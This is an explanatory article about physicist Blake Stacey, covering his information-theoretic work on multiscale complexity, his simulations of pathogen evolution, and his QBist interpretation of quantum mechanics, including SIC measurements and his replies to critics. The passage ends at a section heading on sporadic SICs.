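# Blake C. Stacey: physicist, QBist and critic of the rationalist community

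## Who is Blake Stacey, and what did he do before quantum physics?

Blake C. Stacey is an American physicist who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. He and Christopher Fuchs, a professor there, develop QBism, an interpretation in which a quantum state expresses an agent's beliefs about the results of her own actions. Stacey is also a public critic of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the rationalist community, a movement that grew around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and artificial intelligence and is centred on the website LessWrong. He began his research in complex systems, the study of how many interacting parts produce collective behaviour, and wrote his doctorate on problems from evolutionary biology.

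### Training and posts

In a short profile of himself, Stacey says he studied at MIT and Brandeis University, and he calls his later turn to quantum information theory a "sideways move". He did his early research with the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam at the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That work included a 2009 NECSI technical report on economic markets and systemic risk by Harmon, Stacey and Bar-Yam, which Stacey and his co-authors later cited in *Multiscale Information Theory and the Marginal Utility of Information* (2017). By 2011 he was listing both NECSI and the Brandeis physics department as affiliations on his papers.

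Brandeis accepted Stacey's doctoral thesis, *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, in May 2015. He released a slightly expanded version that September, and its title page already listed the physics department at UMass Boston. In 2014, before finishing his doctorate, he had edited *My Struggles with the Block Universe*, a large volume by Fuchs. In the spring of 2016, Fuchs had him guest-lecture in an honours seminar on American pragmatism and quantum physics.

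He has stayed in Boston since. On a September 2025 paper, supported by the National Science Foundation, he gave his affiliation as the "QBism Research Group" at the university. That December, Fuchs and Stacey (2025) both gave the physics department as their address in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*. The UMass Boston QBism Group's web page lists him only as "Dr. Blake Stacey", with no job title. In *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), a student of Fuchs thanks Stacey for conversations that taught him the technical side of QBism. Because the thanks cover years of study, the December 2025 paper remains the latest firm evidence of his affiliation.

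### Shannon entropy and the trouble with "complexity"

The main theoretical work of his NECSI years rests on Shannon entropy, a measure, in bits, of how uncertain one is about the value of a variable. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads one time in four has about 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the value, with likely values needing fewer questions than rare ones.

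For two variables a and b there is also a joint entropy, H(a,b), the uncertainty about the pair. If the variables have something to do with each other, the joint entropy falls short of the sum of the separate ones, and the shortfall is their mutual information:

I(a;b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a,b).

Entropy is a poor measure of complexity because it is highest in systems whose parts are independent of one another, such as an ideal gas, which nobody considers a model of a complex system. A common fix is to place complexity halfway between order and randomness. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, found this unsatisfying because a box containing a crystal and a gas has intermediate entropy but is not a complex system.

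Their answer was to ask how much information there is about a system at each scale, instead of looking for a single number. By the scale of a piece of information, they mean the number of the system's parts it applies to. In his thesis, Stacey explains the idea with furniture movers. When each mover carries a chair, knowing what one is doing reveals little about the others, but when they carry a grand piano together, a short description of one covers the whole crew.

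Bar-Yam had introduced the tool for this, the complexity profile, in 2004. The profile C(k) is the total information that k or more parts share. For three parts, write S₁ for the sum of the three separate entropies, S₂ for the sum of the joint entropies of the three pairs, and S₃ for the joint entropy of the whole. Then:

- C(1) = S₃
- C(2) = S₂ − 2S₃
- C(3) = S₁ − S₂ + S₃

Adding the three lines cancels everything except S₁. The total over all scales therefore depends only on the parts taken separately. Changing how the parts depend on each other only moves information from one scale to another, so a system with more large-scale coordination has less small-scale freedom.

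### The parity example

If you toss two fair coins and use a third bit to record whether they differ (0 if they match, 1 if they don't), any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third. Checking the bits in pairs therefore doesn't reveal the dependence among all three.

Each bit alone has an entropy of 1. Each pair has 2, and so does the whole system, because the last bit adds nothing new. The formulas then give C(1) = 2, C(2) = 6 − 4 = 2, and C(3) = 3 − 6 + 2 = −1. The three values sum to 3 bits, as they must. Set beside some simpler arrangements of three fair bits, the profile looks like this:

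| System | C(1) | C(2) | C(3) | Marginal utility of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1, up to 3 bits |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, up to 1 bit |
| Two copies and a separate bit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 for the first bit, 1 for the second |
| Two coins and their parity | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3/2, up to 2 bits |

The last two rows both have a total entropy of 2 bits, one less than the 3 bits that independent parts would have. One contains a duplicate and the other a rule linking three parts at once, but a measure that records only this one-bit difference cannot distinguish them.

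The amount of information shared by all three parts can be negative because of how overlaps add up. The two coins share nothing, so their overlap is 0. But once someone knows the parity bit, each coin reveals the other, so given that bit they share 1 bit. The overlap of the two coins is the sum of what they share given the parity bit and what all three parts share, x, so 1 + x = 0 and x = −1. The minus sign marks a dependence between the coins that appears only when one takes the parity bit into account.

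Allen and colleagues note that a description of only the three-way overlap would have to contain −1 bits, which is impossible. A description can convey the information at that scale only implicitly, in the course of describing the rest.

They introduce a new index, the "marginal utility of information", which is based on descriptions of the system that are limited to a given number of bits. A description's utility is the sum of the information it conveys about each part, so one bit that bears on three parts counts three times. The marginal utility is the extra utility that the best possible description gains from each further bit.

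In the parity system any two parts are independent, so the information a description gives about one and the information it gives about the other must together fit within its length, y bits. By symmetry, the best description gives y/2 bits about each of the three parts, for a utility of 3y/2. Each bit therefore adds 3/2 to the utility until two bits have described the whole system, after which further bits add nothing. The figure of 3/2 lies between the 1 of independent bits and the 3 of perfect copies, and no negative values appear. In every row of the table except the parity system's, the two indices carry the same information, and swapping the axes of either curve gives the other.

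They also interpreted the minus sign physically, using a thought experiment called the Szilárd engine. A single atom sits in one half of a cylinder, and an engineer who knows which half can extract a fixed amount of work, k_BT ln 2, from the surrounding heat. If there are three such cylinders and their atoms obey the parity rule, an engineer who knows two bits can locate all three atoms and so extract three units of work. But no partial description lets the engineer extract the energy that belongs to scale three alone.

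The formalism works with Shannon entropy or any other measure that meets two conditions: a set of parts never has less information than a subset of it, and the information in two sets combined never exceeds the sum of the two minus that of their intersection. The dimension of a vector space qualifies. The formalism is hard to apply to large systems because it may require the entropy of every nonempty subset of the parts. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 of these, which is 7 for three parts and more than a thousand for ten, so the worked cases are small or highly symmetric. Tom Siegfried covered the preprint for *Science News* in *There's a new way to quantify structure and complexity*, and the journal *Entropy* published the revised version, by Allen and colleagues, in June 2017.

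In the thesis, Stacey credits the profile to Bar-Yam and the axiomatic foundation to Allen. His own part included a formula for systems in which all subsets of the same size carry the same information, which reduces the input from 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to n. He also worked out a family of examples from geometry, treating lines as parts and points as units of information. In the Fano plane, an arrangement of seven points and seven lines, any two lines share exactly one point, but three lines may or may not share one, so here too what pairs share doesn't determine what triples share.

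### A pathogen on a grid

The thesis's third chapter applies the same theme to biology. It is based on a simulation from Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam (2011), *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics*, which runs on a square grid. Each site is empty or holds a healthy or infected host. In the main runs, hosts spread into a neighbouring empty site with probability 0.1 per step. Infected hosts die with probability 0.2 per step, leaving the site empty. The pathogen spreads to each neighbouring host with a probability called its transmissibility, which its offspring inherit with small mutations.

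The simplest mathematical treatment, the mean-field approximation, assumes that every organism meets the same average surroundings. Under that assumption, a more infectious strain always outbreeds a less infectious one, so transmissibility evolves to its maximum of 1. On the grid, it settled near 0.33. The approximation also predicts that the pathogen can sustain itself at a transmissibility as low as 0.05, a quarter of the lowest value seen in the evolving spatial population.

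To find out why, Stacey and colleagues released mutants with a transmissibility of 0.45 into a population at 0.33. For tens of generations the mutants were more likely to survive than the natives, but after about 74 generations they became less likely to. They had used up the hosts in their own neighbourhood, leaving fewer for their descendants. Biologists often use a newcomer's early growth rate to judge whether it can take over, but in this system that test gives the wrong answer.

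The pair approximation, the usual next step after averaging, also fails to predict the outcome, even though it tracks how often each kind of site neighbours each other kind. To test it, the authors swapped isolated infected hosts of the two strains that had matching surroundings, such as three healthy neighbours and one empty site. These swaps leave every quantity in the pair approximation unchanged, so they should make no difference if those quantities are enough to predict the outcome. The 0.45 strain never took over without swapping, but it did in 1,425 of 10,000 attempts with swapping, because the swaps moved invaders away from the ground their ancestors had depleted.

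The control was a random network, where each site still has four neighbours but short chains of links join all parts of the system. The invaders won 2,233 times in 10,000 on this network, and swapping made no detectable difference. The pair approximation fails on the grid because sites can be far apart, but it may work on the random network.

This result comes from a model that Stacey and colleagues did not fit to any particular disease. The finding that transmissibility settles at a moderate level built on earlier work; according to his thesis, the swapping test and the use of crossing survival curves were new. Ecologists already knew that space matters. The narrower lesson I would draw for biology is that a mild pathogen in nature need not be kept mild by a trade-off inside the host, since restraint evolved on the grid without one.

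### The sideways move

Near the end of the thesis, Stacey describes a link between mathematical biology and quantum theory. Ecologists measure diversity by an "effective number" of species. If two organisms are drawn at random, with replacement, the chance that they belong to the same species is Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the proportion of organisms in species i. The effective number is the reciprocal of that chance. Eight equally common species have an effective number of 8, and the number is lower if a few of them dominate.

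Stacey noticed that the same quantity appears in quantum physics. One can write a quantum state as a list of probabilities for the d² outcomes of a special measurement called a SIC, where d is the dimension of the system. For a pure state, the sharpest kind, the effective number of outcomes is always d(d+1)/2. In the smallest case, d = 2, it is 3 out of 4. He called the connection "one of the oddest bits of interdisciplinary boundary-jumping which I have seen". He also credited his interest in biology and complex systems for a result he had proved in quantum information theory, which corrected earlier work by others. He added that the calculations, taken purely as mathematics, are philosophically neutral.

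He kept working on his earlier subject after the move. In *Multiscale Structure of More-than-Binary Variables*, a 2017 note that lists his affiliation as UMass Boston, he took up a puzzle that Ryan James and James Crutchfield had posed. They had built two systems, each with three variables that can take four values, and every subset of variables has the same Shannon entropy in both systems. The complexity profile and the marginal utility are therefore also the same, although the systems have different structures.

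Stacey's remedy was to add three new variables, each recording whether two of the original variables have equal values. In one system, the new variables always agree with each other and carry about 0.81 bits in total. In the other, they form a parity system with 2 bits, which reveals the three-way rule that the entropies had hidden. The 2014 paper had described the full set of shared-information values as a complete representation of a system's structure, but these two examples show that it is incomplete when information is measured by Shannon entropy. The test makes sense only where the variables share a common set of labels, because renaming one variable's values changes which values count as equal but leaves the original entropies unchanged.

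In *SICs, the Stabilizer Polytope and Majorization*, a September 2025 paper on quantum measurements, Stacey takes the Shannon entropy of a list of coincidence probabilities and relates the probabilities to ecological diversity indices he had used in his thesis ten years earlier.

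## What does he argue about quantum mechanics?

A quantum state is the mathematical object from which quantum theory calculates the probabilities of measurement outcomes. To measure an electron's spin, for example, an experimenter picks a direction and gets one of two results, "+" or "−". In most cases the theory gives only the odds. A system of this kind is a qubit, the simplest quantum system. The Born rule turns a state and a measurement into probabilities:

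P(E) = tr(ρE)

Here ρ is a matrix for the state, E is a matrix for the outcome, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product.

Stacey holds QBism, a radical version of the view that a quantum state is a list of someone's expectations. After a measurement, physicists replace the old state with a new one that fits the result. If the state is a list of expectations, this "collapse" only means that the person has revised them. It would be a sudden physical change, sometimes in a distant place, if the state were a physical thing.

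Fuchs and the physicist Rüdiger Schack developed QBism from a looser school called Quantum Bayesianism. Stacey (2019), in *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism*, traced the name's first appearance in print to a June 2009 paper of theirs. By 2010 they had settled on its two main commitments, that probabilities are personal and that measurement outcomes are too. Stacey has since worked on its mathematics, written expositions with Fuchs and others, sorted out its history and answered critics.

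### Three probabilities make a state

DeBrota and Stacey (2019), in *FAQBism*, a set of answers to common questions, start from the fact that one can write any state of a qubit as

ρ = ½(I + ⟨x⟩σₓ + ⟨y⟩σᵧ + ⟨z⟩σ_z).

I and the three σ's are fixed matrices. The average result along x, counting "+" as 1 and "−" as −1, is ⟨x⟩, which equals 2p(+|x) − 1. The only adjustable parts of the formula are therefore three probabilities, one for each direction. So at least some probabilities must be given the same status as the state.

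Suppose an agent, Alice, gives "+" a probability of 0.8 along x, 0.5 along y and 0.9 along z. Her averages are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and they fix her probabilities for every other direction. Midway between x and z, for instance, "+" has a probability of about 0.995.

If she instead chose 0.9 along both x and z, she would not violate ordinary probability theory, because nobody can make both measurements at once. But the formula would then give "+" an impossible probability of about 1.07 in the midway direction. No quantum state gives 0.9 in both directions, so she has to change at least one of the two numbers.

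Fayngold (2020), in *On Quantum Bayesianism*, objected that probabilities leave out the phases in a quantum state, which govern interference. He pointed out that a spin along x and a spin along y both give even odds when measured along z. But DeBrota and Stacey use three measurements, not one, and the probabilities along x distinguish the two states. Fayngold allowed that the method may work for a qubit but doubted it for anything larger. In every finite dimension, however, there are single measurements whose probabilities determine the state, so his doubt is mistaken. This result doesn't cover systems with infinitely many dimensions, which the QBists mostly set aside.

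The equivalence doesn't show that states are subjective, because a physicist who believes that probabilities are physical facts can accept every step of the argument and conclude that states are physical facts too. The dispute then shifts from quantum states to the meaning of probability.

### Whose probabilities?

Stacey follows the personalist view of probability, which he associates with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. On this view a probability is one person's degree of belief, measured by how she would bet. If Alice gives rain a probability of 0.6, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. If she also gives dry weather 0.6, she will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return one dollar, and so lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss a Dutch book. To avoid it, Alice must make the two probabilities add up to 1, but she is free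 to choose what they are.

Richard Cox derived the same rules by treating probability as the plausibility of a proposition given some information. DeBrota and Stacey prefer de Finetti's approach because Cox's suggests a fact that is already "out there" and merely unknown. In quantum physics, that suggests hidden variables, which are values a system has before anyone measures it. Betting avoids this implication because one can bet on something that doesn't yet exist. They also like the link between betting and action, because they think of science in Darwinian terms, as something that helps agents survive. Both reasons concern how well de Finetti's approach fits their other views. DeBrota and Stacey find no error in Cox's mathematics, and someone comfortable with hidden variables has no reason to switch.

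The QBists' case against objective probability begins with frequencies. If an event has a probability of 0.75, a thousand trials will probably not produce exactly 750 successes. The number is only likely to be close to 750, and "likely" is itself a statement about probability, so defining probability by frequency is circular. Fayngold replied that the same reasoning would make every physical law subjective, since measured forces never match their equations exactly either. He is right that imprecise data don't make a quantity subjective, but the QBists are objecting to the circular definition, and force is not defined as the value that measurements tend towards.

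They also give a quantum example, in which two agents consider the same pair of qubits. The first divides her belief equally between a state in which both qubits are sure to give "+" along z and one in which both are sure to give "+" along x. The second does the same, except that in his second state both are sure to give "−" along x. The agents measure the first qubit along z and get "−", which eliminates the state they shared. She is now certain that the second qubit will give "+" along x, and he is certain that it will give "−". The same result has led agents with compatible beliefs to opposite certainties. An objectivist can still say that at least one of them began with the wrong state, so the example shows only that data can't determine which state to assign without prior beliefs.

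The physicist L. E. Ballentine argued in a letter to *Physics Today* that quantum probabilities are propensities, physical tendencies of a system and its surroundings. Stacey (2023) replied point by point in *A Critical, But Hopefully Cordial, QBist Reply to Ballentine*. Ballentine had cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a Bayesian cannot derive Bell's theorem without an unjustified extra assumption. The theorem limits how strongly distant results can be correlated if local hidden variables produce them, and quantum theory predicts correlations that exceed this limit. Stacey answers that an agent can assign personal probabilities to the hidden variable, derive the limit as usual and then reject the hidden variable. This meets the objection because nothing in the derivation requires probabilities to be objective.

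He argues less well about propensities. Ballentine asserted that quantum probabilities refer to the physical system, and Stacey fairly objects that this assumes the conclusion. But Stacey replies that states and probabilities have equal standing, which a believer in propensities could accept. His response to a thought experiment in which two physicists have different information about a photon has a similar weakness. He says the quantities they write down differently are personal judgements too, which follows if QBism is right but gives an opponent no new reason to think it is.

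### Three tenets

In their December 2025 paper, Fuchs and Stacey explain three of QBism's eight tenets. The first is that the Born rule is a norm for making decisions. Textbooks start with a quantum state and derive probabilities from it. For a QBist, the rule only requires that an agent, Alice, assign consistent probabilities to different experiments. If three of her probabilities imply a fourth that strikes her as absurd, she may revise any of the four. One can write the rule without a quantum state, using only the probabilities of a SIC measurement and some conditional probabilities.

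Fuchs and Stacey acknowledge in *QBians Do Not Exist* (2020) that a Dutch-book argument can't fault someone for breaking the Born rule, because such arguments don't apply across experiments that exclude one another. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020), by Stacey, DeBrota, Fuchs and Jacques Pienaar, identifies a conflict between her belief that the system is a quantum one and her belief that its probabilities follow some other rule. This argument binds only people who already accept quantum theory, and the reason to accept the theory is its success in experiments. Fuchs and Stacey admit as much when they call the question of why the world favours the Born rule the genuine mystery.

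The second tenet is that probabilities do not constrain nature, even when they equal 1. With the numbers above, Alice should be certain of getting "+" along the direction whose components are 0.6, 0 and 0.8. Fuchs and Stacey compare such certainty to a person's complete faith that a partner will never cheat, which may be the best bet available but can still turn out to be wrong.

This matters most for entangled particles. If one member of a pair is on Earth and the other on Mars, Alice can sometimes measure the first and predict with certainty what measuring the second would show. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that a certain prediction must correspond to something real on Mars. QBists reject that inference. They say that only Alice's expectations about what will happen to her if she goes to Mars and measures the second particle have changed, so nothing has travelled faster than light.

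Fuchs and Stacey add that a single four-level system, treated mathematically as two qubits, violates the same Bell inequality with no distance involved. This comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because distance is a good reason to expect the two results to be independent once hidden causes are fixed, and nobody expects that within a single system. Their case for locality depends on the tenets themselves.

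According to the third tenet, a measuring device is an extension of the agent, like a prosthetic hand, and the outcome of a measurement is her own experience. The reason for this tenet is a puzzle called Wigner's friend. A friend in a closed laboratory measures a spin and sees one of two results, while Wigner, outside, assigns the whole laboratory a state in which neither result has occurred. The two descriptions conflict if both are physical facts, but not if Wigner's state covers only what he will experience when he opens the door or asks a question. Wigner worried that his description put the friend in "suspended animation". Fuchs and Stacey answer that his state includes his belief that she is a conscious person, and that assigning it gives him no control over her.

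### Other people and the outside world

If outcomes are private, one might ask how scientists agree. Andrei Khrennikov objected to QBism using a theorem by Masanao Ozawa, which he read as proving that two distant observers who measure the same quantity always get the same result. In *Whose Probabilities?*, Stacey (2023) replied by asking who assigns the probability of 1 to that agreement. For a QBist, every ingredient of the theorem, including the state and the choice of measurements, is some agent's judgement. The theorem can therefore show only that an agent who accepts its conditions should expect two results of her own actions to match.

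This shows that the theorem doesn't refute QBism, because Khrennikov had to assume that the mathematics describes two people's experiences. But it doesn't explain why scientists' reports agree so reliably. QBists can say that Alice should expect Bob's answer to match her own result, and that she learns his answer through another measurement. That gives her a way to bet on whether they will agree, but it doesn't explain why they do.

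The most common charge against QBism is solipsism, the idea that only one's own mind exists. DeBrota and Stacey reject it because they understand quantum theory to be about what happens when an agent acts on something outside herself, so without an outside world the theory would have no subject. They concede that QBists have little to say about what the outside world is made of, and describe finding out as the goal of the project. Fuchs and Stacey have since speculated that this world might consist of countless small acts of creation, of which measurements are a special case.

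Fayngold thinks QBists are inconsistent because in one passage they ask whether physics should describe what exists before it describes who observes it, yet they also claim that quantum theory is a tool for an agent's expectations. The two are compatible, since someone can believe that electrons exist and deny that quantum states do. He raises a better question about where degrees of belief come from. An experimenter who knows nothing about a beam of electrons has to learn her probabilities from long runs of data, and he argues that the beam's real state determines those data.

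QBists have a partial answer in a theorem of de Finetti's, which Fuchs, Schack and Carlton Caves extended to quantum states. If Alice thinks the order of a long series of trials doesn't matter, she can treat them as if they shared an "unknown state" and expect her starting guess to matter less as results come in. This explains why she should learn from the data even if there is no true state to discover, but not why the data settle into stable patterns, which Fayngold thinks the state explains.

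Other critics say QBism cannot explain things. Solid-state physicists explain the firmness of matter by the Pauli exclusion principle, which stops electrons from sharing a state, and that explanation doesn't seem to involve any agent. DeBrota and Stacey reply that calling a rock solid means saying how it will respond when someone squeezes it, so the explanation already involves an agent. They add that science has often advanced by giving up a kind of explanation, as when Newton declined to say what gravity was. The first reply shows that QBists can make the same predictions about rocks, but it doesn't explain what makes a rock firm whether or not anyone squeezes it. Their only answer to that question is the second reply, that asking for such an explanation may be a mistake.

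The philosopher Wayne Myrvold asked whether a QBist designing a nuclear waste store should ignore decays that will happen after her death. DeBrota and Stacey answer that the agent may be a community, much as someone buying life insurance is betting on behalf of a family. This deals with the practical worry, but it stretches a definition that was originally based on one person's experience.

### Why being Bayesian isn't about the Bayes rule

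The Bayes rule gives the probability of F in the light of E:

P(F|E) = P(E|F) P(F) / P(E)

In the personalist account, the basic requirement is that the beliefs a person holds at one time should be consistent with each other. Stacey (2022) argued in *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism* that the Bayes rule comes later in that account and needs extra assumptions, although many people take "Bayesian" to mean someone who revises every belief by that rule.

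Suppose that on Sunday Alice gives rain on Monday a probability of 0.4. She gives rain on Tuesday a probability of 0.7 if Monday is wet and 0.2 if it is dry. Her overall probability for rain on Tuesday must then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. If she said 0.5, a bookmaker could arrange a set of bets that would lose her money whatever the weather. Alice holds all these probabilities on Sunday and has not revised any of them.

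On Monday it rains. Under the Bayes rule, she would move to 0.7 for Tuesday. But suppose she also discovers that the weather records she relied on came from another city, and settles on 0.5. Her Sunday beliefs were consistent with each other, and so are her Monday beliefs. Stacey credits this point to Ramsey and concludes that following the rule is often sensible but not obligatory.

A strict Bayesian would answer that Alice should apply the rule to everything she learned, including the mix-up over the records. The physicist Markus Mueller similarly told Fuchs that a person's complete experience up to now should determine one correct set of probabilities. Fuchs and Stacey reply that nobody has a complete list of their experiences. Their reply works for surprises, because on Sunday Alice had no probability for a mix-up she had never thought of, but it is less persuasive for events she did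 foresee.

QBists have loosened their position on the Bayes rule. In 2019, DeBrota and Stacey described it as a condition on how an agent should *expect* to revise her beliefs. A year later, Fuchs and Stacey wrote that she need not even expect to follow it. In both versions, collapse resembles applying the rule, since new experience changes expectations, but it isn't an instance of the rule.

Fuchs and Stacey also used the distinction to answer an objection by the philosopher John Earman, who claimed that for these Bayesians a quantum state could not evolve between measurements, since beliefs change only when new information arrives. They gave the example of a forecaster who on Monday writes down the chance of rain for each day of the week. The chances differ from day to day, but they are all beliefs she holds on Monday. In the same way, the Schrödinger equation, which governs how states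 evolve, connects Alice's present expectations about measurements at different times.

### Against many worlds

Hugh Everett introduced the many-worlds interpretation in the 1950s. Its supporters, including Yudkowsky, hold that the quantum state is real and never collapses, and that every outcome happens, each in its own branch. The physicist Sean Carroll has suggested that QBism is a way of coping for people who don't want to accept many worlds, and that they will eventually accept it because both camps treat probability in a Bayesian way.

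Stacey and his co-authors think QBism and many worlds contradict each other. If the universe has one real state, that state fixes the correct state of every part of it, but QBists hold that no system has a correct state. Many-worlds supporters also need the evolution of the universal state to be a physical process, because it produces the branches. Fuchs and Stacey rewrite this evolution as a set of conditional probabilities, which makes it as personal as the state. These arguments establish that nobody can consistently hold both views, but they don't count against many worlds for someone who rejects personalist probability.

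DeBrota and Stacey also argue against many worlds. Its supporters usually remove the Born rule from the theory and try to derive it from the rest. The algebra may yield a number for each branch, they write, but nothing justifies calling that number a probability when every branch occurs. They also note that one could invent an elaborate many-worlds story for Robert Spekkens's simple toy theory, which is known to be based on ordinary hidden variables, and that the story would reveal nothing about how the toy theory works. The first objection is serious and familiar, but DeBrota and Stacey state it in a few lines without examining any particular derivation. The second shows that a many-worlds story can be superfluous, but not that it is superfluous in quantum theory.

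### Setting the record straight

In his historical papers, Stacey tries to establish who believed what. For *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism*, he went through his collaborator's early writings and listed the ideas that QBists had to give up. In a 2002 paper, Caves, Fuchs and Schack wrote of having "maximal information" about a system, which suggests that the information is about hidden facts. They also described two scientists who pool their data and reach agreement, although QBists now hold that data are personal.

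In the late 1990s, Fuchs looked for the essence of quantum theory in the way one person's measurement disturbs what another can predict. That idea faded partly because hidden-variable theories could reproduce the basic effect too easily. In a 2000 article, Fuchs and Asher Peres treated detector clicks as events outside the agent. Caves told Stacey in November 2019 that he does not subscribe to QBism.

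Stacey concludes that readers should cite almost nothing from before 2009 as QBism. The quotations support this, and they are often unflattering to Fuchs. Critics who attacked the older papers also have a partial excuse, since Stacey admits he had not drawn a firm line himself until then.

The other paper, *Von Neumann Was Not a Quantum Bayesian* (Stacey, 2014), disputes a claim that appeared on Wikipedia from April 2012, that the mathematician John von Neumann was the "first quantum Bayesian". Stacey checked the claim against von Neumann's writings. In his 1932 book on quantum mechanics, von Neumann defined an expected value as the average over a large collection of identical systems, which is a frequency view of probability. By about 1937 he had adopted John Maynard Keynes's view of probability as an extension of logic. He also described pure quantum states as properties of systems, which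 no QBist could accept.

Wikipedia's source was a book by R. F. Streater. Stacey traced the mistake to a formula near the end of the 1932 book that looks, in hindsight, like a special case of a quantum Bayes rule. But von Neumann derived it by sorting large collections of systems into smaller ones, and Richard von Mises, the leading frequentist of the time, used Bayes' theorem in the same way.

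## What are SICs, and what has he shown about them?

A SIC, or symmetric informationally complete measurement, consists of d² pure states in dimension d, spaced so that every pair overlaps by the same amount. The overlap of two pure states is the probability that a system prepared in one will pass a test for the other. For a SIC,

|⟨πᵢ|πⱼ⟩|² = 1/(d+1) whenever i and j differ,

where πᵢ is the i-th state. A qubit has d = 2, so its SIC has four states with overlaps of 1/3. Physicists picture the pure states of a qubit as points on the surface of a sphere, and the four SIC states are the corners of a regular tetrahedron inside it.

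A measurement needs at least d² outcomes for their probabilities to determine any quantum state in dimension d. Such a state has d² − 1 adjustable numbers, and so does a list of d² probabilities that must add up to 1. The probabilities of a SIC's d² outcomes fix the state, so anyone who knows them can calculate the probabilities for any other measurement.

In the earlier qubit example, Alice needed three separate spin measurements to determine a state, but QBists would prefer to use just one. In classical physics, a single ideal measurement of every position and momentum would determine the results of all others. In *Is the SIC Outcome There When Nobody Looks?*, Stacey (2018) treats a SIC as the nearest quantum counterpart, a "Bureau of Standards" experiment that an agent can use as a reference for expressing all her other expectations.

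### The Born rule without a quantum state

Suppose Alice plans to make some measurement with outcomes labelled j. She could send the system straight into it, or she could make the SIC measurement first. In its SIC form, the Born rule gives her these probabilities for the direct route:

q(j) = Σᵢ [(d+1)p(i) − 1/d] r(j|i).

Here p(i) is her probability for outcome i of the SIC measurement, if she were to make it. The conditional probability r(j|i) is her probability for outcome j given that the SIC measurement came first, gave i and left the system in the i-th SIC state. QBists call this equation the *urgleichung*, German for "primal equation".

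The quantum rule resembles the classical law of total probability, Σᵢ p(i) r(j|i), which averages the conditional probabilities with weights p(i). The quantum rule multiplies each weight by d + 1 and then subtracts 1/d.

In this example, a qubit is in the first SIC state, and the final measurement tests whether it is in that state. The table shows how each of the two rules gives the probability of "yes".

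| SIC outcome | Probability p(i) | Chance of "yes" after it | Classical contribution | Quantum weight 3p(i) − 1/2 | Quantum contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Both answers are right, but for different experiments. If Alice makes the SIC measurement first, half the time it leaves the qubit in another state, and she should expect "yes" with probability 2/3. If she skips it, the qubit stays in its original state, and she should be certain of "yes". The classical law gives the wrong probability only when someone applies it to a reference measurement that nobody made.

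The quantum weights can be negative. For a qubit in the state opposite the first SIC state, the SIC probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the weights are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The probability of "yes" is then −1/2 + 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0, as it should be. Stacey attaches little importance to the minus sign. Only the p(i) are probabilities that Alice could bet on, and rearranging the algebra can move the negative numbers from the weights to the conditional probabilities.

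As with the three spin measurements, Alice can't choose her SIC probabilities freely. For a qubit, none of them can be above 1/2.

### How close the two rules can get

Any measurement with d² outcomes whose probabilities fix the state can serve as the reference, not just a SIC. Physicists call such a measurement a MIC, for minimal informationally complete. Each MIC, together with a choice of states for it to leave behind, gives its own version of the Born rule. In every version, Alice multiplies her list of reference probabilities by a matrix, Φ, to get the weights. In the classical law the weights are the probabilities themselves, so the matrix is the identity, I.

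In *Symmetric Informationally Complete Measurements Identify the Irreducible Difference between Classical and Quantum Systems* (2020), DeBrota, Fuchs and Stacey asked which reference brings Φ closest to I. They measured the distance by the size of the matrix I − Φ, and allowed any "unitarily invariant" definition of size. Such definitions depend only on the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. For a SIC, one of these factors is 0 and the rest equal d, so for a qubit they are 0, 2, 2 and 2. The three proved that no MIC gives a smaller distance than a SIC under any of these definitions.

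A faulty SIC device is an example of a worse reference. Suppose half the time it gives a random outcome regardless of the qubit, but still leaves behind the SIC state that matches that outcome. Its probabilities still determine the state, because Alice can correct for the noise. But her weights become 6p(i) − 5/4, and the stretching factors rise to 0, 5, 5 and 5. Part of the gap between this rule and the classical law comes from the poor device rather than from quantum theory. By minimising the distance, DeBrota and his co-authors meant to remove every such contribution.

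They also proved that no MIC allows an agent a larger share of the possible lists of probabilities than a SIC does. For the qubit SIC, the lists that quantum theory permits fill about 30 per cent of the volume of all possible lists, compared with under 4 per cent for the faulty device.

The theorem compares only measurements with exactly d² outcomes, so it doesn't cover references with redundant ones. It is a result in linear algebra and doesn't favour QBism over its rivals; a supporter of many worlds can accept it too. Someone who believes in hidden variables can explain the gap between 2/3 and 1 by saying that the SIC measurement disturbs the qubit. Stacey sets disturbance aside in a footnote, arguing that the classical ideal is to read off a system's properties without disrupting them. That ideal is a sensible baseline for measuring the gap, but it doesn't rule out disturbance as the cause.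 To argue against hidden variables, he needs Bell's theorem, which he brings in through an unusual SIC in dimension 8.

### The sporadic SICs

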